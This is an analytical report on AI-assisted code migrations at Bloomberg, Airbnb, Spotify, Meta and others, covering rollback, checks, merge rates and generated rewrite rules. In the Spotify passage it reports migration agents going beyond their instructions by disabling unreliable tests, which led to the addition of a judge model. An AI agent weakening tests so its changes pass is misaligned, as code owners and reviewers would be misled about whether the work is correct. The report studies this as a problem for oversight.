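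The system saved states based on activity, such as file edits and test runs. Airbnb's rule, that a file advances only after passing a check, is a better guide to which states to keep. On one task where a useful halfway state often existed, resuming succeeded on 67% of failed attempts.

Saved states also matter when some of the work is outside the code. Graviet and Shah built a task that depended on a database outside the project's version control. Restoring the whole machine succeeded in four runs out of five, while restoring only the code edits, or starting again, succeeded in none. Test files have no such hidden state, so Airbnb could easily have restarted any of them. A migration that also converts stored data is harder to restart.

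### Going back one stage at a time

A team often can't tell which step caused a failure. *Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to search for it, called staged rollback. Their system, SynapseFlow, writes fuzz harnesses, which are small programs that feed generated inputs to software to find bugs. It works in four stages: the model documents the functions to test, writes short pieces of code that use them, joins the pieces, and turns the result into a finished harness.

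The system then compiles the harness and runs it for 30 seconds on an empty input. The rollback works like this:

1. If the harness fails, keep the output of stage 3 and generate stage 4 again.
2. After more than three failures, go back to the output of stage 2 and regenerate everything after it.
3. If that keeps failing too, go back to the output of stage 1.
4. If the failures continue from there, give up.

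(The printed pseudocode starts one stage later than the explanation in the text, which these steps follow.)

When generated code is faulty, SynapseFlow returns to an earlier output and generates the code again rather than asking the model to repair it, because Zhang and colleagues found that repairs often introduced new errors. Successful harnesses took an average of 7.78 stages, and the minimum was four, so most rollbacks didn't go back far. When the researchers replaced the stages and rollback with a single prompt and up to ten retries, the harnesses reached 46.7% fewer branches of the code under test. Because this comparison removed both, it doesn't show how much the rollback contributed.

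The paper also offers a mathematical argument. A stage that succeeds with probability P and may be retried k times has a 1 − (1 − P)^(k+1) chance of eventual success. If four stages each succeed 80% of the time, all four succeed 41% of the time, or 85% with one retry each. But the formula holds only if the system notices a failure at the stage where it happens and each retry is independent of earlier attempts. SynapseFlow checks the early stages only for problems such as calls to functions that don't exist. A subtler mistake in stage 1 may go unnoticed until the final test, and every attempt in between will inherit it.

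*HerAgent* (2026) describes a more selective version for setting up the software that a coding agent needs. The system first tries to repair the failed block of commands, starting from the last state that passed its checks. If the repair budget runs out, the model uses the evidence to decide which earlier block was probably at fault and returns to it. This can save a lot of repeated work when the diagnosis is right. SynapseFlow's fixed order is slower but doesn't depend on a diagnosis.

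### Repairing code after wrong instructions

The mistakes so far have been the model's own, but a person can also give it a wrong instruction, for example by misreading a sample of failures and adding a bad rule to the prompt. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wrong instructions on five models, using 538 short Python programs with known bugs. The experiment had four parts.

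In the first part, each model received either a correct diagnosis of the bug, a confident diagnosis that pointed to the wrong place, or no diagnosis. The table gives the share of programs that passed all their tests afterwards, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
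| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

When asked separately, the models usually recognised that the wrong diagnosis was wrong. They often followed it anyway.

The second part measured ordinary repair. The models started from the original bug in programs they had failed to fix without a diagnosis. They had up to five attempts, with the failing tests to guide them. Most successful repairs came in the first two attempts.

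The damage occurred in the third part, which used programs that failed more tests after the wrong diagnosis than before it. For up to five rounds, GPT-5.1 Codex wrote a new wrong instruction based on the current code, and the model under test had to act on it. The tested model could see a failing test each time, but it rarely deviated from the instructions.

In the fourth part, the wrong instructions stopped and the models had five attempts to repair the damaged code. Most of the programs never recovered, and the recovery rate was far lower than in the second part. In one example, Qwen3-Coder began with a program that passed 26 of its 84 tests. After one repair the program passed 23, and on the fifth attempt the model ran out of tokens before producing any code.

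Jaiswal and colleagues' conclusion that the damage is irrecoverable is too strong. They describe the starting point as the only difference between the second and fourth parts, but the programs differed too. The fourth part contained only programs on which a model had already failed through five rounds of bad advice, and these may have been harder to begin with. A fairer test would have models repair the same programs from both the original and the damaged versions. In the published outline of the scripts, a program also counts as recovered only if it passes every test, so a model that undid all the damage but left the original bug would count as a failure. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning and a limit of 5,000 tokens per answer, and the programs were much smaller than a real codebase.

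Even so, the result agrees with what Graviet and Shah found about sticky mistakes, and the practical advice takes little effort to follow. If an instruction turns out to be wrong, the team should go back to the version from before that instruction and correct the instruction before running the model again. At Airbnb, that would mean recording which version of the prompt produced each file. Otherwise, an engineer who removes a bad rule from the prompt can't tell which of the 3,500 files it already affected.

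### Handing over to a person

The people who finished Airbnb's last files started from the model's failing versions, and Covey-Brandt reports that this saved time. He doesn't compare it with starting from the original tests, but the claim is plausible. An engineer who opens a file with eight good tests and two bad ones can rewrite only the bad ones. A person is also more likely than the model to notice that the whole approach is wrong and return to the original.

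The engineer should therefore receive the original file as well as the failing one, along with the latest errors and a short summary of what the model has tried. After 50 attempts, the failing version may contain workarounds for errors that no longer occur. The engineer must also be able to edit the model's version directly, which some teams at Bloomberg could not do with the pull requests they received.

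## Bloomberg: two migrations with different checks

Airbnb's engineers could correct the model's unfinished files directly. At Bloomberg, a central team generated the changes, and the teams that owned the code had to review, test and deploy them. Corchero and colleagues describe two such campaigns from the first half of 2026. One moved C++ projects from an in-house build system to the widely used CMake. The other moved Python packages from a shared set of installed libraries to a format in which each package bundles its own.

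Neither migration was urgent. In the past, a central team would have published instructions for every other team to follow, and each team would have run into the same problems separately. The central team estimated that migrating one repository (a project's store of code) took a person a day or two, so teams often put such work off. The central team wanted to know whether a language model could reduce the work enough to make these migrations worth doing.

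### Five stages

Both pipelines take each repository through the same five stages.

| Stage | Performed by | C++ builds | Python packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort and collect | Ordinary code | Project type, build files | Package type, build files, source code, production records |
| 2. Write the prompt | Ordinary code | A template for the type | A template for the type, or a generic one |
| 3. Make the change | Model | Extracts data, which templates turn into a build file | Edits the files itself |
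| 4. Check | Ordinary code | Data format, build, unit tests | Seven rules, packaging, a start-up test |
| 5. Describe | Model | Writes the pull request's description | Writes the pull request's description |

If a check failed, the pipeline called the model again with the errors. The central team running the migration then read the finished pull requests in batches to catch clear mistakes before passing them to the code's owners for review. Google also had these two human checkpoints after its automated checks.

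The campaigns differ most in the third stage. Bloomberg's old C++ build files follow a well-defined format, so the model only has to read one and list its source files, libraries, compiler flags and custom rules. A template then writes the CMake file. If the result is wrong, either the model misread something or the template has a bug, and one correction to the template fixes it for every repository. (Some teams go further and have a model write the conversion rule itself.)

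The Python packages ranged from bare scripts to mixtures of C++ and Python, and no template could cover them all. The model had to write the packaging configuration, rearrange the source files and update the build. Python runs took an average of 63 turns and about seven minutes, compared with 13 turns and 48 seconds for C++. Bloomberg mainly used Claude Opus 4.6 for Python and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for C++. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

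### Sorting repositories and turning some away

The first stage assigns each repository to an archetype, Corchero and colleagues' term for a group of repositories that have a similar structure and need a similar migration. In an earlier campaign, the team used a model for this step, but it sometimes assigned the same package to different archetypes on different runs, which made failures hard to trace. The Python pipeline instead looks up each package in a registry.

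The C++ tasks fell into three types. The 1,877 tasks of the first type followed a company-wide standard so closely that a conventional tool could convert the projects without any model. The pipeline opened pull requests for 44% of the tasks in the second type and 63% in the third.

The 1,880 Python tasks fell into 18 types. For three of these types, covering 337 tasks, the central team wrote dedicated prompts of 500 to 600 lines each. The other tasks received a generic prompt, and the pipeline labelled the result as a starting point for the owners to finish.

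Even the three types with dedicated prompts didn't always produce a pull request. The simplest did 80% of the time, and the other two about 55%. In most of the remaining cases, the pipeline stopped by design because it found something it couldn't migrate safely, such as a dependency it couldn't identify or several packages in one repository. Stopping seems better than sending owners a plausible pull request that can't work, which would waste an afternoon and make them less willing to open the next one.

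### Records of what runs in production

A Python package has to declare the libraries it needs, and the source code alone is an unreliable guide to them. Some imports matter only in tests, some belong to features that nobody uses any more, and a plugin may load a library that the main code never names. Bloomberg keeps records of which scripts and modules its programs load in production, so the pipeline can compare those records with the imports in the source:

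- A library that appears in both gets the version that the program already uses in production.
- A library that appears only in the source may be optional or dead, so the model hears about it without a fixed version.
- A library that appears only in the records is usually there because another library needs it, so the pipeline leaves it out.

Another problem is that a module's name can differ from the name of the package that provides it. `PIL` comes from `pillow`, `yaml` comes from `PyYAML`, and many packages provide modules whose names begin with `google`. The central team built one table matching modules to packages for the whole company instead of working out the matches separately for each repository.

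The records also showed which version of Python each program used and which scripts still ran. They helped when a range of library versions could work on one group of servers and fail on another. Corchero and colleagues consider this information essential, but they didn't run the same packages with and without it, so nobody knows how many errors it prevented. A script that runs only once a year may well be missing from the records.

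### One error in two pipelines

Feedback loop depth is how far an error can travel before it reaches the first check that can catch it. To compare the two pipelines, suppose that the model in each one fails to declare a library that the program needs.

In the C++ pipeline, the old build file lists six libraries and the model extracts five. The format check passes because a list of five is still valid, and the template writes a build file with five libraries. The build then fails because the program calls functions that only the missing library contains. The pipeline sends the error back to the model, which rereads the old file and adds the missing name. No person sees the mistake in this loop, which Corchero and colleagues call shallow.

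In the Python pipeline, the program is a script that writes a report and can upload it to cloud storage. The upload function imports a module whose name begins with `google`. Several packages share that prefix, and the model declares the wrong one. The new package still builds, because Python doesn't look for a module until it reaches the line that imports it. The start-up test runs the script with `--help` before and after the change. It passes because the script prints its options and exits without uploading anything. The seven rules cover mistakes the team has seen before, such as old configuration left in place, and this isn't one of them. The central team and the owner both read the declaration, and it looks reasonable to them. The owner merges and deploys the change, and the first upload fails.

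That loop is deep, which also affects where the work can resume. The C++ pipeline can retry from the step that failed, but after the failed upload, Corchero and colleagues would have to rework the migration from the start. No check had confirmed that the earlier steps were right.

Depth depends on which checks a team runs as well as on the kind of migration. A Python project might have its own test of the upload function, but the pipeline opened pull requests without running the projects' tests. One owner complained that a change had broken some of these tests. The central team now plans to run each project's tests before opening a pull request, which would make the loop shallower for every package with good tests.

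### Keeping the model out of the checks

As newer models arrived, the central team let them do more. It relaxed some of the code that had analysed imports for earlier models, and replaced short instructions with longer reference documents. But it never had a model check the changes, and its working rule was to "expand the LLM's role in generating changes, but not in verifying them". The Python tool ended up with about 4,300 lines of ordinary code, 230 lines that deal with the model, and about 3,600 lines of prompts and reference documents.

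The reason is that a faulty check can let the same mistake into hundreds of repositories, while a mistake in generating one change affects only one. A model's behaviour can also change between versions, so a check that worked for one version might not work for the next.

At the music-streaming company Spotify, a migration agent's edits had to pass ordinary builds and tests, and then a second model, the judge, compared them with the original request. Spotify added the judge because some agents went beyond their instructions, for example by disabling unreliable tests, according to its *Background Coding Agents* (2025). The judge vetoed about a quarter of several thousand sessions, and in half of those the agent then corrected itself. But Spotify had not measured how often the judge was right. By March 2026 the company had removed it because it was too rigid and blocked valid changes, according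 to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026). Newer models did well enough with verification steps in their prompts, and Spotify kept the builds.

Spotify's judge could reject a change that had passed the builds and tests, but it couldn't approve one that had failed them, so at worst it rejected a good change. The same is true of Google's check of whether an edit was necessary, which a model also performs. Bloomberg's rule is therefore probably stricter than it needs to be, since what matters is that a model's approval never replaces a build or a test.

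A smaller Bloomberg project shows why instructions to a model don't count as checks. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds and fixes minor code-quality problems. Its instructions asked for about ten changed lines per pull request, but the median pull request changed 37 lines and the largest changed 168. Later, the team using the agent raised the limit to 100 lines and added a script that rejects anything longer.

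### What the owners decided

Corchero and colleagues counted every pull request opened by 30 April 2026 and recorded its status on 30 June, which left at least two months for a decision on each. "Undecided" means the pull request was still open or software had closed it, for example after long inactivity. The last row is calculated from their counts.

| | C++ builds | Python packages |
|---|---|---|
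| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| Undecided | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |
| Merged, as a share of those decided | 80.9% | 32.6% |

The most common outcome in both campaigns was no decision. The undecided shares differ by only ten percentage points, while the share merged among decided changes differs by almost fifty. Stronger checks seem to have affected what owners decided much more than whether they decided. This is plausible because a build file that already compiles is easier to approve, but somebody still has to spend time on it, and most of the benefit is long-term and goes to the company as a whole.

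Corchero and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from generating changes to receiving them. This is convincing for C++. The pipeline opened its pull requests in a few short bursts, but owners merged them at a steady rate that hadn't slowed two months after the last burst, so generating them faster would not have sped up merging.

The Python numbers fit the conclusion less well. The pipeline opened pull requests for only a small part of its 1,880 tasks, and the 31 merges amount to under 2% of the tasks. Owners rejected two thirds of the changes they ruled on. Better changes, or at least better-tested ones, would probably have helped.

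Pull requests also go undecided outside these two campaigns. In the talk *What We Learned Deploying AI within Bloomberg's Engineering Organization*, Zhang (2025), the company's head of technology infrastructure, reported that open pull requests and the time to merge both rose after Bloomberg introduced AI tools, but he gave no figures. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of 600 unmerged pull requests by AI coding agents on GitHub and found that no person had meaningfully engaged with 38% of them.

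Corchero and colleagues expect companies that keep all their code in one repository to avoid this form of the problem, because a single change can update everything at once. They cite *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* as evidence. That seems optimistic, because Google uses a single repository but still splits large changes among the code's owners, and the same paper lists review and roll-out as bottlenecks.

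### Does loop depth explain the gap?

Owners merged C++ changes at more than three times the rate of Python changes. Corchero and colleagues attribute much of this gap to feedback loop depth. C++ owners received changes that had already compiled and passed their tests, while Python owners had to deploy a change to find out whether it worked, and took the blame if it didn't. But they also name several other differences between the two campaigns, and two campaigns are too few to separate the effects.

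The C++ projects were more alike, so a fix for one often helped many others. The C++ campaign also started earlier, and that extra time would have raised its total, since merges were still arriving at a constant rate in June. Comparing every pull request at the same age, say 60 days after it opened, would remove this advantage, and the team presumably has the dates to do it.

Owners may also have seen a change to a build system as less risky. Elsewhere, merge rates do vary somewhat with the kind of change. Among the 33,596 agents' pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues studied, people merged 74% of those that changed builds, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. But these gaps are much smaller than the one at Bloomberg, and Python packaging is arguably a build change too, so the kind of change by itself explains little of Bloomberg's gap.

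The C++ campaign also had a part-time engineer to support reviews. This could account for a good part of the gap, even though the two campaigns differ least in the undecided share, which such an engineer would probably reduce most by prompting owners and answering their questions. An engineer who helps an owner repair a faulty change can also turn a rejection into a merge.

Only the Python campaign had starting-point pull requests, which count in its merge rate even though owners were supposed to finish them. Corchero and colleagues don't discuss them as a factor, and they explain little of the gap in merge rates. The three types with dedicated prompts produced 212 of the 294 pull requests, leaving about 82 from the generic prompt. Even if owners merged none of those 82, the rate for the other 212 would be only 14.6%.

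A migration at Spotify helps separate uniformity from depth. Spotify had about 1,800 data pipelines, written in three frameworks, to move to new datasets. In two of the frameworks, the code was much the same across the company but rarely had tests that ran during the build. In the third, Scio, tests were more common but the code varied a great deal from team to team. According to the fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, the engineers gave up on Scio because they couldn't write a prompt that covered all the variation. For the two uniform frameworks they rolled out 240 pull requests, and the owning teams had to test each one by hand before merging.

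In that case, uniformity determined which code the agent could migrate, and the missing tests determined who checked it. The same may well be true at Bloomberg, where the varied Python packages would explain why the pipeline opened so few pull requests and the deep loop would explain why owners turned down so many of them. Spotify doesn't report how many of its pull requests owners rejected or ignored, so its experience doesn't show how much each factor contributed to Bloomberg's merge rates.

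### Rejected changes that owners used anyway

The 64 rejected Python pull requests came from 51 repositories. The owners of 34 of these repositories later completed the migration themselves, and 14 of them reused most of the generated changes. Counting those 14 as successes would raise the Python rate from 10.5% to about 15%, and counting all 34 would raise it to about 22%.

The lower figure is safer because some of the other 20 teams might have migrated without the pull request, although it may have prompted them or shown them how. Corchero and colleagues report no similar follow-up for the C++ rejections, so the corrected Python figures shouldn't be compared with the C++ rate of 34.2%.

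A common reason for starting a new pull request was that only the bot could write to the branch, the separate copy of the code that held the generated edits. One owner found the pull request "very useful" but needed to repair some broken tests. The owner asked another AI tool to add the repairs, but it opened a new pull request instead, which the owner merged. Bloomberg counted the original pull request as rejected, although most of the work in it may have gone into the code. The branch would have been a good place to resume if the owner had been able to write to it, which the central team plans to allow.

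Merge counts pose the same difficulty in public projects. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests by coding agents. Only 36% showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason for rejection. Merge counts can also overstate what agents do alone, since reviewers added their own edits to 28 of 364 merged pull requests before the merge.

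It would be more informative to follow each repository until its migration is complete and then compare the final code with what the model generated. Ziftci and colleagues made roughly this comparison at Google when they measured how many characters people had changed. At Bloomberg, the comparison would also show how many undecided pull requests people had copied code from.

Corchero and colleagues estimate that the merged changes saved well over a thousand person-days of manual work, which is about the total for 698 C++ migrations at two days each. The two-day estimate comes from the team that built the system. The total leaves out the time owners spent reviewing and testing, as well as the cost of building the pipelines, which was far higher than the cost of running the models.

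### Starting points for rare cases

Writing a dedicated prompt, a data collector and a set of checks takes engineering time. Corchero and colleagues found that this wasn't worthwhile for types with about 20 repositories or fewer, because handling each special case took more effort than it saved. For those types, they recommend a pull request that a developer refines.

The label on such a pull request matters because an owner who thinks the change is finished may check it too lightly. A general warning is less useful than a mark at the exact place where work remains. In Spotify's dataset migration, the right replacement for some fields depended on how the team used the data. The engineers told the agent to leave those fields unchanged and add a comment above each one with a link to the guide written for people. The owner could then see which decisions were still open.

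### Asking for the change first

The central team sent its pull requests to owners who hadn't asked for them. By contrast, over three months, one team started Pomona, the agent for small fixes, by hand whenever it wanted another change, aiming for one a day. Williams and colleagues report that the team decided on all 39 pull requests and merged 32, with a median time to a decision of 2 hours and 14 minutes. Four of the seven rejected pull requests were duplicates, created when somebody started the agent again before anyone had reviewed the first result.

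This isn't a fair comparison with the migrations, because two thirds of Pomona's changes fixed violations of a style checker's rules, and an owner can judge most of those by reading them. But evidence from an earlier Bloomberg tool supports the same conclusion. *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (2023) found that engineers accepted more automatic patches when the tool suggested them in pull requests that were already open, where somebody was already thinking about that code.

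Corchero and colleagues now want to let teams request a Python migration when they are ready to deploy and test it. This would probably leave fewer pull requests undecided, since a team that asks for a change has already set aside some time for it. It would help less with teams that never ask, and there may be many of those in a migration without a deadline.

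## Reviewing a generated rule instead of each edit

In the C++ pipeline that Corchero and colleagues describe, a model extracted data from each repository, and engineers wrote the templates that turned the data into build files. A model can also write the whole conversion rule. A person reviews the rule once, and ordinary software then applies it to every file, using very little computing and no further model calls.

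### One rule and three lines of code

Suppose a JavaScript team wants its messages to go to a log file instead of the browser's console. In ast-grep, a tool that searches and rewrites syntax trees, the rule needs two lines:

```
pattern: console.log($MESSAGE)
fix: logger.info($MESSAGE)
```

`$MESSAGE` is a metavariable, a placeholder that matches any single expression.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
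| `console.log('Saved')` | `logger.info('Saved')` |
| `console.log(user.name)` | `logger.info(user.name)` |
| `console.log('Saved', user.name)` | No change |

The rule misses the third line because the call has two arguments. ast-grep's *Pattern Syntax* gives a similar example and explains that a name starting with three dollar signs, such as `$$$ARGS`, matches any number of arguments. With that placeholder, the rule changes the third line to `logger.info('Saved', user.name)`. But if `logger.info` records only its first argument, the user's name disappears from the log without an error, because JavaScript ignores extra arguments.

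The missed line is easy to find by searching for `console.log`. The lost name is harder to notice, and a reviewer can't see that problem by reading the rule, because the problem depends on how somebody wrote `logger.info`.

### Writing the transform from ten examples

An early test of this approach came from Meta in October 2024. Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms*, had a model write small Python programs, called transforms, that rewrite other Python programs. The method works like this:

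1. The model reads three pairs of programs, each before and after the change, and describes the change in words.
2. It revises the description up to ten times, because the first version often leaves out unusual cases.
3. Using the description and the examples, it writes a function that takes a program's syntax tree and returns a changed one.
4. The system runs the function on ten example pairs, including the first three.
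5. If an output is wrong, the model receives the counterexample: the input, the expected output and the actual one. If the function crashes, it receives the error message. It then explains what went wrong.
6. The model rewrites the function with the help of that explanation, and the system tests it again. This continues until all ten examples pass, for up to 50 attempts.

No person takes part in this loop, but the written description would be a good human checkpoint. One change in the study removes unused variables. A reviewer could ask what should happen to `n = save(report)` when nothing uses `n`, since deleting the line would also stop the program from saving the report.

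Cummins and colleagues tested 16 kinds of change, from removing `+ 0` to replacing a loop with a library call. For each kind, there were ten example pairs for the model, ten hidden pairs and ten programs that needed no change. The programs averaged 11 lines. For comparison, the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, also read ten examples and rewrote the unseen programs directly.

| | Direct rewriting | Generated transform |
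|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

Precision here is the share of outputs that exactly matched the expected program. Recall is the share of programs needing a change in which the method changed anything, rightly or wrongly. Direct rewriting changed every such program, so its recall was perfect. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so the high recall raises direct rewriting's score to 0.75 even though about 40% of its outputs were wrong. For a reviewer, the fall in wrong outputs from about 40% to 5% is more informative than either F1 score. Exact matching also counts an equivalent program as wrong if the model wrote it differently, which probably lowered the score for direct rewriting more.

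The transforms were perfect for seven of the 16 changes. They did worst at turning a loop with a condition into a Python list comprehension, where precision was 0.73. Arithmetic changes took 1.5 attempts on average, and optimisations took 11.8.

Cummins and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3.1. The smaller models needed many more attempts, but their finished transforms worked about as well, whereas direct rewriting got worse with smaller models. This suggests that the quality of the transforms depended largely on the tests, since a weak model can keep trying until a good function passes. A team should therefore put effort into choosing the ten examples.

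All of these models are old, and a current one would surely make fewer mistakes when rewriting 11-line programs directly. The saving in reading doesn't depend on the model as much. The average transform was 34 lines long, about the length of three of the test programs, and its length stays the same whether it changes three files or three thousand. (Code that edits syntax trees does take longer to read, line for line, than the edits it makes.)

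### Rules from real changes

*Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (Allain, Blot and colleagues, September 2026) set a harder task. The researchers gave a model 2,207 changes that people had made to Java and Python code, one at a time, along with eight sample rules. For each change, the model wrote a rule in one of three languages: ast-grep or GritQL, which both work on syntax trees, or Comby, which matches text but recognises brackets, strings and comments. The researchers then applied the rule to the old code and checked whether the result had the same syntax tree as the human version.

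They tested GPT-5.4, the open-weight GPT-oss-120B and the small Llama 3.1 8B. The match rate varied by dataset and rule language, from 12% to 68% for GPT-5.4, from 7% to 69% for GPT-oss-120B and from 0% to 26% for Llama. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 with ast-grep, usually its best rule language. The published match rates appear to cover only the rules that ran, so the last column is the product of the two before it.

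| Dataset | Typical change | Rules that ran | Matches among those | Matches among all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galappaththi | Single statements that misuse a Python library | 93.0% | 67.5% | 63% |
| ManySStuBs4J | Single-statement Java bug fixes | 85.6% | 62.5% | 53% |
| PyMigBench | Python library migrations across several statements | 81.2% | 57.6% | 47% |
| BugsInPy | Python bug fixes within a function | 82.6% | 54.1% | 45% |
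| Defects4J | Java bug fixes within a function | 78.4% | 49.4% | 39% |
| JMigBench | Java methods moved from version 8 to 11 | 73.3% | 51.5% | 38% |

The two datasets of single-statement changes rank highest, which fits Allain and colleagues' conclusion that rules suit local edits much better than edits to whole functions or several statements. A local edit usually has one recognisable form, while a larger one may add an import, change a declaration and alter every use, and the rules for these parts have to be consistent with each other.

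Comby is a partial exception. On the Java methods, all of GPT-5.4's Comby rules ran when the prompt included related examples, and 60% matched. But these rules were long and contained few placeholders, so many were probably near-copies of the original change. Such a copy can pass the main test, because the test applies each rule only to the code that produced it. Allain and colleagues also counted how often the correct rules matched other code in the same dataset, and some matched more than 20 times. This shows that a rule can apply elsewhere, but not that its edit would be correct there.

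Most of the rules that didn't run had formatting faults, such as a stray explanation or a missing separator. These faults do little harm because the tool rejects the rule immediately. The more serious failures were rules that ran but were too specific to reuse or made only part of the change.

One sample rule in the paper shows why it is hard to get the scope right. In machine-learning code, `fit_transform` measures the range of a dataset and uses it to rescale the data. Test data should be rescaled with the range measured on the training data, so the rule, written in Comby, replaces the call with `transform`. The rule has placeholders for the object and the argument, but the variable that receives the result must be called `scaled_x_test`, so it misses a file that uses the name `x_test_scaled`. Replacing the name with a placeholder would fix that, but the rule would then also change the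 line that rescales the training data, where `fit_transform` is correct. A single example doesn't show the model which names matter, so a person who knows the purpose of the change has to decide.

Allain and colleagues used real code, one example and one attempt, while Cummins and colleagues used tiny programs, ten examples and up to 50 attempts. The low match rates in the later study therefore don't contradict the 0.95 in the earlier one. A migration team could copy the earlier method by converting ten files by hand and testing each version of the rule against them.

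### The same rule in other projects

A reusable rule has to work on code the model has never seen. Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates*, tested this on Java projects that no longer compiled after a library update. An agent wrote a repair program for one project, and the researchers applied it unchanged to others with the same problem. They tried 16 of these programs, all written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 129 projects and repaired 43.

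In 72 of the 86 failures, the program found nothing to change. The other 14 all came from one rule that changed too much. A library had moved its annotations (labels attached to code) from `javax.annotation` to `jakarta.annotation`, and the rule renamed them. But the full name of `@Nullable` also begins with `javax.annotation`, although it belongs to a different library that hadn't moved. The rule renamed it too, which caused a new compilation error in 14 of the 15 projects. A similar renaming rule for `javax.validation` repaired 16 of 20 projects.

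The compiler caught this mistake in every project. Tests can also make a bad rule obvious. In *SPELL*, Ramos, Gamboa and colleagues (2026) had a model invent and test its own migration examples, then write scripts from them. They chose a suitable script for each of 18 real Python projects. In ten of them, every test that had passed before still passed. In qutip, 29 edits cut the number of passing tests from 1,585 to 147, and in pywbem, 16 edits cut it from 2,499 to zero. One broken import can stop a whole test suite, so these drops don't mean that most of the edits were wrong, but they are large enough that nobody would have merged the result by accident.

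### Reading the rule and its results

Some mistakes pass the compiler and are hard to see in the rule. Ahmed (2026), in *Guided Generation of Linux Kernel Semantic Patches with Small Local Language Models*, studied rules for updating drivers, the parts of Linux that control hardware. The rules are written in Coccinelle, a language Linux maintainers already use for such changes. One generated rule contained `sizeof(ID2)`, which should give the size of some data. When `ID2` stands for `&scan`, the address of the data, the edited driver contains `sizeof(&scan)`, which compiles but gives the size of the address instead. A C programmer would probably spot this quickly in the driver, but could easily approve the rule.

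The rules in Ahmed's study also differed in how much they changed. A Claude agent's rules reproduced 66 of 122 human conversions, and 70% of the files they changed were correct. Rules from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model running on a laptop with a good deal of scripted help, reproduced 35 on average, and 74% of the files they changed were correct. Part of that help was a compiler check that withheld a rule if its output didn't build and the model couldn't repair it. Ahmed argues that maintainers would rather have a rule that converts fewer files than one whose results they must all check. That seems right as long as somebody keeps a list of the files the rule didn't change.

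The small models failed when a change involved several connected places in the code. One migration changed a function's return type, the value it returned and the field that registered it. None of the small models converted any drivers, while the Claude agent converted 14 of 20, so such changes are harder for rules but still possible.

The main benefit of reviewing a generated rule is that the reviewer has a single object to inspect, correct and run again. A good test of one file is also evidence about every other line of the same form that the rule edits, whereas it would provide little evidence about the next file if a model edited each one separately. However, a mistake in the rule can affect all of those lines, including the ones without a test.

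It therefore makes sense to review the rule and then a sample of its results. Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, already requires something like this for large, low-risk changes under its *Chrome Large Scale Changes* policy. One reviewer approves the proposal, so the author doesn't need approval from the owners of each directory. A second person spot-checks the edits and approves them all with one command.

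A random sample of edits will usually miss rare mistakes. If a rule is wrong in 10% of places, 20 random edits have an 88% chance of including at least one mistake, but if it is wrong in 1%, the chance is only 18%. Choosing which edits to read by their form should work better. Ahmed's system groups its training examples by replacing their names and numbers with placeholders. A team could group the finished edits the same way and read one or two from each group, which would separate `sizeof(&scan)` from the harmless `sizeof(scan)`.

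Even a good rule seldom finishes a migration. *FreshBrew* (2025) tried to migrate 228 Java projects to Java 21 with a ready-made set of rules from OpenRewrite, a conventional tool. The tool couldn't analyse 69 of them, and Reyes and colleagues put the overall success rate at 7%. OpenRewrite is meant to save developers time, not to complete migrations unaided, so a person or an agent still has to make the remaining edits.

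Those edits should go in separate commits after the commit that applies the rule. If the team finds an error in the rule before the merge, it can restore the original code, correct and rerun the rule, and reapply the later edits. After the merge, other people will have built on the faulty lines, and the team may need a second rule to repair the first one's changes.

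## Ladybird and Bun: two ports to Rust

A rule works well when many edits have the same form. Porting a program to another programming language changes almost every line, and the edits vary far more. In 2026, two projects used agents to port large amounts of code to Rust. In February, the web browser Ladybird ported part of its JavaScript engine, the component that runs the scripts in web pages. In May, Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript outside a browser, ported all its code in the language Zig.

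One person led each port. Andreas Kling, Ladybird's founder, steered his agents with hundreds of small prompts. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, set up loops that ran dozens of agents at once and corrected the loops when something went wrong. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. Most of what we know about the Bun port comes from his account.

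Both teams wanted Rust because of how it handles memory. In C++ and Zig, the programmer is largely responsible for freeing memory the program no longer needs. Using memory after freeing it, an error called a use-after-free, can crash the program or expose it to attack. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause this error, except in blocks labelled `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for preventing it.

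### The same bytes from two engines

A JavaScript engine splits a script into words and symbols, builds a syntax tree from them, and turns the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for the rest of the engine. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) explains that he started with the parts that do this because they were relatively self-contained and well covered by test262, a large set of JavaScript tests. He decided what to port, in what order, and what style the Rust code should follow. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did the translation. Kling then asked different models, in several passes, to look for mistakes and bad patterns.

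The port took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. That is under 2,000 lines a day, few enough for one person to look through, although Kling doesn't report how many he read. He estimates that the port would have taken him several months by hand.

From the start, Kling required the Rust version's output to match the C++ version's byte for byte. This is stricter than an ordinary test and needs less preparation, because the old version supplies the expected result and any script can therefore serve as a test. A mismatch also helps to locate the mistake. If the two syntax trees differ, the mistake is in the parser or an earlier stage. If the trees match but the bytecode differs, it is in the bytecode generator.

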